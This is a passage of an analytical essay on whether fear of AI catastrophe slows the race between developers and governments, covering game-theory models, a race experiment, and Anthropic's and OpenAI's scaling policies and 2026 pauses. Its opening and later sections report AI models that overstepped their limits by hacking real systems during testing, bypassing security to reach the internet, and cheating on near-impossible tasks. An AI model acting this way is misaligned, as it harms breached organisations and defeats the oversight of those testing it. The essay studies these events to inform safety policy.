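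All three incidents were discovered partly by luck. Hugging Face noticed an intruder, and AISI's security staff noticed odd network traffic. Nobody in Australia noticed the third incident, so the government there depended entirely on OpenAI to find and report it. A more capable system that concealed its activity might give no warning.

### Different lessons from the same events

The two organisations that investigated most closely largely agree on the causes. Both found that models facing nearly impossible tasks looked for ways around the rules. In the Hugging Face case, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI also found that some of its training had rewarded this kind of cheating. In October, AISI (2026) pointed to failures of alignment as well as its own test security, meaning that the model did not reliably stay within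 the limits people had set for it.

But people can accept all this and still be reassured. OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during the same hacking test, and the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software it has in ChatGPT. Perhaps, then, companies only need to take as much care when testing their models as they do when selling them. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* treats the breach as a lesson in ordinary computer security, which is to isolate whatever runs code and guard the passwords. This is good advice, but on its own it gives no reason to slow AI down. The law firm Pinsent Masons also mentions commentators who wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools rather than true accidents.

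Another comforting conclusion is that one careless company was to blame. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether the company could face criminal charges. Holding a company responsible is reasonable, but people can do so without thinking that AI in general is dangerous. Later evidence suggested that the problem was not limited to OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta disclosed within weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, and by late September the Wall Street Journal had reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

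Beijing, though, could still see a careless American industry as the culprit. China's government has dismissed some of the warnings about AI as "fearmongering" intended to hold the country back, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). But it doesn't dismiss all of them. Thorbecke also cites a warning in a Chinese safety framework that AI may show a self-accelerating trend.

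The Hugging Face breach gave the United States and China a new reason to compete. The company wanted an AI model to help it analyse the attack, but the leading American models refused because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so it used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that this raised fears in the United States that safety restrictions would drive customers to Chinese rivals. The accident became an argument for fewer safeguards, even though it had happened partly because OpenAI had switched some off. In *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), Chinese experts said the episode showed the value of open models and that "blocking technology" would not address global risks. They were asking for cooperation, but on terms that would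 suit China's developers.

People may also get used to accidents. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance and described how it happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986. Engineers found damaged seals after several flights, and each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI, whose staff decided on 27 June to let the evaluation continue, and at AISI, which admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as they improved. It is too early to tell whether politicians and the public will go the same way, but one would expect it to start with a series of breaches with minor effects.

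### What the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl produced

Hopeful forecasters can point to the Cuban missile crisis as a fright that led to agreements. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries were close to war for thirteen days. President Kennedy later put the odds of war at "between one in three and even", according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. One of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline, and in August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

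The treaty did not cover underground tests. Negotiators had been working on a complete ban since 1958 but could not agree on inspections. After the Cuban missile crisis the Americans still wanted seven a year on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev offered three. Even leaders who had just been through the crisis could not agree on a number, so they dropped the part of the ban that needed inspectors. Both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Neither the treaty nor the hotline limited the number of weapons, and the Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

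A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, states adopted two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency. One requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other sets up a system for providing help. Diplomats moved this quickly partly because the agency had issued voluntary guidelines on the same subjects shortly before. Neither convention limited how many reactors a country could build or set a safety standard for them. A convention on reactor safety followed in 1994, and the last reactor at Chernobyl ran until 2000.

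Both events caused far more fear than anything AI caused in 2026, yet governments still agreed most readily on how to communicate with each other, and they relied on proposals that already existed. The Chernobyl comparison is also discouraging because radiation is easier to detect than an AI accident, since it crosses borders and any country with a detector can find it. Sweden learned of the disaster within two days even though Moscow was hiding it, while Australia took 83 days to learn of a breach in its own system.

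The new incident channel between Washington and Beijing fits this pattern. American officials announced the plan before the leaders met (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Unlike in 1962, no crisis between the two countries came first. The summer's breaches may have helped, but Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to resume the talks.

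If a much worse accident happened now, governments would probably adopt whatever measures were ready. Rules on reporting incidents are close to ready, but an agreed limit on AI development and the inspections that would make it credible are not. This is a good argument for the preparatory work that the July signers asked for. Without that work, frightened governments in Washington and Beijing might agree only to measures that need no inspections, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did.

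## Does fear of catastrophe slow a race?

Even if accidents or arguments eventually make every leading developer and government fear the same disaster, each must still decide whether to slow down when its rivals might not. The second premise concerns this decision. A frightened party will sometimes slow down. But under other conditions, a purely self-interested party will race even when it fully expects the race to end in disaster, and making the disaster more likely won't change its decision.

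### Two parties, one prize and a possible disaster

In a simple model, two parties compete for a prize worth 100. Each decides once whether to race or to pace, without knowing the other's choice. If they make the same choice, they split the prize equally. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. Racing may cause a disaster that destroys the prize, so a party's expected payoff is its share multiplied by the chance of no disaster. If both pace, there is no danger and each gets 50.

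| Chance of disaster if one races / both race | Both pace | Race alone | Pace while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 20% | 50 | 0.9 × 90 = 81 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.8 × 50 = 40 |
| 50% / 60% | 50 | 0.5 × 90 = 45 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.4 × 50 = 20 |
| 50% / 95% | 50 | 0.5 × 90 = 45 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 |

With risks of 10% and 20%, racing is best whatever the rival does. It yields 81 instead of 50 if the rival paces, and 40 instead of 9 if the rival races. Both parties therefore race and get 40 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both parties know about the danger, but it is too small to outweigh the bigger share from racing.

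With risks of 50% and 60%, each party does best by copying the other. If the rival paces, pacing is worth 50 and racing 45; if the rival races, pacing is worth 5 and racing 20. Mutual pacing and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or an assurance game, like the earlier game between two governments. But here a party needs more trust in its rival to pace. If q is the chance that the rival paces, pacing is worth 50q + 5(1 − q) and racing is worth 45q + 20(1 − q), so a party should pace only if q is above three quarters, compared with one half in the earlier game.

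With risks of 50% and 95%, pacing is best whatever the rival does, since even against a rival that races it yields 5 instead of 2.5. This is a harmony game, in which each party's own interest leads to the outcome that is best for both.

A lone racer is equally dangerous in the stag hunt and the harmony game, but a second racer adds far more danger in the harmony game. Joining the race raises a party's share fivefold, from 10 to 50, so the party gains by joining unless that cuts the chance of survival to less than a fifth of what it was. In the stag hunt the chance of survival falls from 50% to 40%, so the party still gains, but in the harmony game it falls from 50% to 5%, so the party loses.

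A party can believe that disaster is almost certain and still race. If the chance of disaster is 90% whether one party races or both do, pacing against a racing rival is worth 1 and racing is worth 5. The danger doesn't favor either choice, because the party faces it either way. A winner-takes-all prize has a similar effect. If the slower party gets nothing, racing against a racing rival beats pacing at any risk short of certainty, because a small chance of half the prize is better than nothing.

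*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this logic furthest. In its model of a near winner-takes-all race to artificial general intelligence, the size of the shared risk does not affect whether a player waits or deploys. Players in a "suicide region" deploy early even though their expected outcome is negative, and a greater danger makes this region larger. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the runner-up gets very little. Second place has been quite valuable in most industries, although a state that feared permanent domination might well see the prize as all or nothing.

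Outsiders can't easily tell which of these games developers think they are playing. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world. But a party in any of the three games could sincerely say the same, because each prefers mutual pacing to mutual racing, though in the prisoner's dilemma it would then break the agreement. Nobody asked whether a developer would still pause if it could race secretly against rivals who had stopped, which is the question that would distinguish the games.

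### More rivals and more information

Developers can also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of this choice. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

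A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so this raises the team's expected payoff by εse/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en). If that value exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety.

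More teams therefore mean less safety. Each one is less likely to win, so it gives less weight to the disaster it would cause if it did, while the advantage from cutting corners stays the same. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
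|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Information is dangerous here because teams can use it to work out when they would gain by cutting corners. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When every team knows the others' capabilities, a leader with a close runner-up cuts its safety just enough that the runner-up no longer gains by cutting its own. The leader's safety level is then the capability gap between them divided by e, so the danger is greatest when the lead is narrow.

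There are exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. Adding teams can also lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because a weak and therefore reckless team is then less likely to win. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

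Every team in this model regards disaster as the worst outcome, or joint worst, yet most cut corners on safety. Lowering enmity makes them more careful because they lose less if a rival succeeds. But the model leaves out some ways fear might slow a race. Teams can't choose to wait, so someone always builds the AI. They also choose only once, so a team can't slow down, watch what its rival does and then decide again.

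### Watching a rival and answering it

A party that can watch its rival and respond may be able to escape the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the first game, with risks of 10% and 20%, repeats until a disaster ends it, and each party values the next round at 60% of the current one. Suppose also that both agree to pace, and that each will race forever once it sees the other race.

Pacing for ever is worth 50 / (1 − 0.6) = 125. A party that cheats gets 81 in the first round. If its rival notices after that round, both then race, and racing from any round onwards is worth 40 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.6), or about 77. The cheater reaches the second round only if there has been no disaster, so cheating is worth 81 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 77, or about 123, slightly less than pacing. If the rival needs two rounds to notice, the cheater gets the larger share twice, and cheating is worth about 147. The danger is the same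 in both cases, so whether the parties hold back depends on how soon they find out about cheating.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) develops a much richer version of this idea. Two firms each continuously choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits, and the rate of disaster stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

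The danger changes during a race, so they summarise it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing for ever, starting from the threshold, worth exactly what it is worth under the true, changing rate. For strategies that depend only on the current state of the race, there are three regions:

| Effective hazard | If g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1 | Equilibria |
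|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, and no permanent pacing from the threshold |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | From 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, and no race at full speed in every situation |

The lower boundary is the extra profit growth both firms get from racing together instead of pacing together. Below it, both firms would rather race, so they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma and have no coordination problem to solve, though the public might prefer that they pace. Suppose racing together adds 0.3 a year to the growth rate of each firm's profits. Then the effective hazard must be at least 0.3 a year before the firms will pace, and at a constant hazard of 0.3 the chance of disaster is about 26% every year. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms lose only their future profits in a disaster, and note that pacing gets easier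 if firms also care about what happens to everyone else.

In the middle region, a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, as in the stag hunt. In one of the paper's examples, with an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead could slow down to the speed of the safety threshold until its rival catches up. If the rival races regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing at once. That small difference is enough to keep the race going. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, the leader's decision to slow down leads to permanent safety.

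Above the upper boundary, a leader gains from pacing briefly even if its rival never slows down, because the safe interval is worth more than the lost lead. This is the strongest case of fear slowing a race without an agreement. Faster safety progress and more patient firms also favour pacing. But if capabilities are already far beyond the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of danger and lost growth, so in the pacing equilibrium the firms race on.

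Hidden progress makes restraint harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm develops an AI system internally for a period L, and its rival sees the system only at deployment, so a firm that cheats gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. In the middle region, if the hazard always stays below the upper boundary, the firms can sustain pacing only when L is short enough. Once the effective hazard reaches the upper boundary, they can sustain it however long the lag, and below the lower boundary they can't sustain it at all. Firms in the middle region could therefore gain by letting outsiders see their internal systems. Developers do keep their strongest systems internal for a while, so the lag is realistic, but it's hard to say how long it can be before pacing fails.

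Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, covers a harsher case in which a firm that stops can never start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the date at which a firm would stop even if its rival stood still. But if firms learn of a stop too slowly, they may race until a disaster is certain, because neither expects the other to notice its restraint in time. Each firm may also suspect that its rival is the kind that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh study this suspicion in a version of the model where each firm does better to stop immediately if the other does. They show that every equilibrium ends in disaster when there is little trust, while with moderate trust there is one equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately and another in which they race to ruin.

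Faster detection can even hurt at moderate levels of trust, because each firm loses less by waiting to see the other stop, and if both wait, neither stops. Speeding up detection further solves this problem. The September model seems closer to AI developers' situation because they can resume after a pause. But a company that expects to lose its best staff and customers during a pause might see stopping as nearly irreversible.

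### How much time a common rule might buy

These models show under what conditions parties hold back, but not the dates when they would do so. The economist Gan tried to estimate those dates in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). He models a period that starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose what share of their compute to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three, and finishing earlier raises a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan models verified restraint between countries separately.

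| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| One rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Race with the contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Race with the contest twice as decisive | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

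The common rule is the one that maximises the laboratories' own joint payoff, and it nearly halts capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls further, to 4.1%, if all three laboratories also devote 25% of their compute to safety instead of 5%.

Under the common rule, the laboratories accept another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is their monthly discount rate. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of 8.3 points, for two reasons. It counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, which raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 points. A month's delay also gives its rivals a better chance of winning the prize, which adds the remaining 7.5 points.

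Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by Kokotajlo's team, the AI Futures Project, which chose them by judgement, so they shouldn't be read as findings. He also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability research, and fitted the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model therefore doesn't establish how fast laboratories race or that competition is the reason. It shows how strong the contest must be if they race at the assumed speed, and the results change a lot if the contest is weaker. When it is half as decisive, the laboratories voluntarily take almost as long as they would under the common rule with a 12-month limit.

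The results also depend on the assumed level of danger. Gan also fitted the model to a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which the common rule lowers to 3.8%. If the chance at full speed is set below about 12%, no strength of contest makes the laboratories race at the assumed speed. He cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates are below that threshold, but points out that an estimate for a full-speed race should be higher than one for AI in general.

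The comparisons between cases are more useful than the dates. If one laboratory alone cuts its capability research to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of the one the common rule achieves. This supports Anthropic's remark that a lone pause would accomplish much less than a joint one, but a drop of 18 percentage points would still be large if the numbers were right.

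Like Armstrong and colleagues, Gan finds that more competitors usually increase the danger. In his model, two laboratories devote 11% of their compute to capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. Four or five laboratories devote as much as the model allows, and the chance rises to 81%. His result on openness is very different from theirs. If every laboratory immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. The two models describe different kinds of openness. A developer that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to hurry, but it gains nothing by hurrying if the rival immediately receives everything it discovers. Real releases are late and incomplete, and they would also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model omits.

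Safer technology doesn't always make a race safer. In Gan's model, when every laboratory must spend 25% of its compute on safety but speed is not limited, the laboratories raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a model of two rival states, that this effect can increase the risk. If the states are not yet using the riskiest version of a technology, making that version safer may tempt them to use it.

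For example, suppose both parties in the two-party game are pacing in the stag hunt, where the risks of racing are 50% and 60%. If engineers then make the technology safer, cutting those risks to 10% and 20%, racing becomes best for both parties, and the actual chance of disaster rises from zero to 20%. The engineers would have to cut the risks much further to make a race nearly safe.

Stafford and his co-authors also found that a lagging state may be more dangerous than one that has caught up. If the two states are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard gambles on a technology it doesn't yet understand, because cutting corners is its best chance of winning. If it catches up, it can compete more safely. When hostility is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits, and the risk rises if it catches up.

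### What people did in a race experiment

All these models assume that the parties calculate well and care only about their own payoffs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how real people behave. They recruited volunteers online, paired them and told them to imagine running companies that were developing a technology. The main analysis covers 338 people.

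In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, or each player won 50 if they tied.

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

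The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found practically no difference. They also expected players' general taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict who would choose Unsafe, but it didn't.

The researchers added the 10% group after seeing these first results. Players in the two riskier groups chose Unsafe somewhat less often than players in the 10% group. (One caption in the paper reverses this, but the test statistics and the discussion both support the direction given here.) Fear of a setback may therefore have had some effect, but the experiment detected no further effect from raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90%.

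The design may explain part of this. In a nine-round race in the 90% group, against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins outright, with only a 10% chance of a setback, and can expect to earn about 99. A player could therefore win by taking a small part of the maximum risk, even though that maximum sounds frightening. A developer may reason the same way about skipping one test.

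The researchers also looked at the course of each race, which they had not planned as a test. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The rival's Unsafe move roughly doubled the odds, depending on the statistical model. This fits the stag hunt, where a party does best to copy its rival, but it also fits ordinary retaliation. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

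The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose Safe in a round, the one who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern disappeared or reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these associations as causal, since each move depends on everything that came before it.

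The setback in the experiment was also private, hitting only the player who had taken the risk. In the models above, a disaster hits everyone, so a careful party suffers from a careless one. People might be even less restrained by a risk that falls partly on others, or they might be more careful if they could destroy someone else's company along with their own. The experiment can't show which, and its volunteers were not running laboratories. It is still useful evidence that people in a race respond to their rival's last move as well as to the size of the danger.

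### Which beliefs about risk restrain a party

Most AI experts' estimates of the danger are too low to deter a party that cares only about the prize. In the two-party game, racing against a pacing rival is the better choice unless a lone racer has more than a 44% chance of causing a disaster. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. The survey asked a different question, and the 44% depends on the game's invented 90–10 split, but a chief executive who accepts the researchers' estimates and thinks only of profits probably faces something like the prisoner's dilemma.

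Whether a party races depends greatly on how bad it thinks a disaster would be. So far, a disaster has been worth 0, no worse than losing the whole market to a rival. If a party also counts the deaths, it might value a disaster at minus D. With risks of 10% and 20%, racing alone is then worth 81 − 0.1D, which falls below the 50 from mutual pacing once D is more than 310. Against a racing rival, pacing is worth 9 − 0.1D and racing 40 − 0.2D, so pacing is again better once D is more than 310. A party that thinks a disaster is a little over three times as bad as the prize is good will therefore pace whatever its rival does. The threshold for D rises to 710 with risks of 5% and 10%, and to 3,910 with risks of 1% and 2%.

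A government that values its citizens' lives should pass these thresholds fairly easily, while a company that counts only its shareholders' money may never pass them. This is a reason to expect more restraint from governments than from companies when both estimate the same risk. For the same reason, it matters whether leaders think an AI catastrophe would destroy only their business or kill everyone.

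But fear of catastrophe slows a party only if it thinks its own racing makes disaster more likely. Government B in the earlier example trusted its own engineers and feared its rival's. Suppose its prize is also 100, and it puts the chance of disaster at 5% if it races alone and 50% if only the rival does. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first, so B puts the chance of disaster at the average, 27.5%. Against a racing rival, pacing is worth 5 − 0.5D and racing is worth about 36 − 0.275D. Racing is better for every value of D, and its advantage grows as D rises, because B thinks that joining the race makes disaster less likely.

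If the rival paces, B prefers to pace too once D exceeds 710. The more B fears a disaster, the more it gains from a halt it can trust, but also the more it loses by holding back if the rival keeps racing.

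## Have AI companies held back when their rivals might not?

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models, at least temporarily, if its safety measures fell behind what those models could do. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise, partly because its competitors might not stop too. In November it delayed its next model by at least six weeks, although no rival had agreed to do the same. OpenAI had already stopped some of its training twice that year. Episodes like these should show whether companies ever give up speed, money or rank while unsure about their rivals.

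### The promise to pause and its removal

Anthropic made its promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks. If a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards against misuse and theft, called an AI Safety Level. It described the second and third levels in detail and left the higher ones largely undefined until it knew more. If a model gained a capability before the matching safeguards were ready, the company would have to pause.

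Anthropic (2026) later said it had hoped that other companies would copy the policy and that each threshold would be an occasion to take new evidence to governments and competitors. It also hoped that by the time models reached the higher levels, governments would be helping with safeguards that no company could build alone.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic within months with broadly similar frameworks. Anthropic put its own third-level safeguards into effect in May 2025 and considered the burden reasonable. The thresholds worked less well, because Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were ambiguous. A company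 will struggle to persuade rivals to stop at a threshold if it isn't sure whether its own models have crossed it.

Governments helped less than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the higher safeguards looked unachievable. The research organisation RAND had described a security standard that would protect a model from the most capable state hackers, and judged it "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said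 this could leave the world less safe than if nobody had paused.

This claim is stronger than the models of racing support. In Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint still lowers the risk, by about a quarter as much as a common rule does. Anthropic could be right if its safety research and influence, which the model does not include, matter a great deal. But the company has an obvious interest in believing that its presence at the frontier makes everyone safer.

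Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". So it dropped the promise in advance, before it had to choose, at the higher levels, between pausing and breaking its word. The most damaging evidence against the premise would be if it had dropped the promise because a particular rival had overtaken it.

The old promise was weaker than Anthropic made it sound in version 3.0, where it wrote that the earlier policy applied regardless of what other developers did. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. A footnote in the October 2024 version went further, allowing that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 made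 this exception the general rule.

### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, sets out its remaining commitments to delay in an appendix about competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that can automate AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further.

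Anthropic promises to delay in two cases. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument. It will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it has to.

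Anthropic also makes a weaker promise. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it, but it "will not necessarily delay" anything.

None of these commitments covers the second premise's case, in which a careless rival is close behind. In that case, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic (2026) added a line to this effect in April, after readers had asked for clarity, and said that it had always been free to pause.

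The second case is also hard to satisfy because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive company would be enough to release Anthropic from the promise. If there are four competitors and Anthropic is 80% sure about each, it can be only 41% sure about all four, assuming its doubts about them are independent.

These conditions became relevant in the autumn, when Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). But probably neither promise to delay applies. Anthropic has no clear lead if, as Amodei wrote in November, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. And after the summer's events involving OpenAI, it would be hard to find strong evidence that every competitor has the risk contained.

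### Clauses in the other companies' frameworks

OpenAI's equivalent policy is the Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules, so this clause may not last.

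In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presented its precautions as recommendations for the industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

A clause in OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shares its values, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, and it has never applied the clause.

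The three frameworks resemble the stag hunt. As long as every developer keeps strong safeguards, none of these clauses gives anyone an excuse to weaken theirs. But if even one company, whether or not it is one of the three, releases a dangerous model without such safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements, Google has a reason to reconsider its own, and Anthropic's promise to match its competitors lapses. The clauses permit the others to weaken their safeguards but don't require them to.

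### The pauses of 2026

| | Length | Reason or occasion | What continued | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks | The Hugging Face breach | Other training | Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins that summer |
| OpenAI, September | 20 September to 1 October | A model got onto the internet without permission | Work on less capable models | Amodei urged the industry to slow down that month, but committed Anthropic only to admitting independent evaluators |
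| Anthropic, November | At least six weeks, until January | Better security and alignment | Smaller-scale research | OpenAI's leaders proposed limits; Google DeepMind reported rapid gains |
| Anthropic, waiting period | 14 days after training each new frontier model | A first step towards a speed limit | Other uses of the model | No matching rule announced that day |

The first pause, which OpenAI announced on 18 August, covered only some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. In a broader pause in September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for eleven days. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an internal model had bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs without live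 internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed its own failures. A company whose models keep breaking out has to repair its containment whatever its rivals are doing, so these pauses are rather weak evidence for the premise. They do show that a frontier developer can stop its most valuable work at short notice and restart it later. Fudenberg and Koh's harsher model, in which a firm that stops can never restart, therefore fits these pauses poorly.

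Anthropic's delay is better evidence because no incident forced it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a paragraph of Amodei's essay, in which he wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It therefore moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then.

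Constantin reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which delayed some launches. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities leads. During the 14-day waiting period, the company won't use a new frontier model for research that would improve later ones. Amodei called the waiting period an experiment and said it might grow longer.

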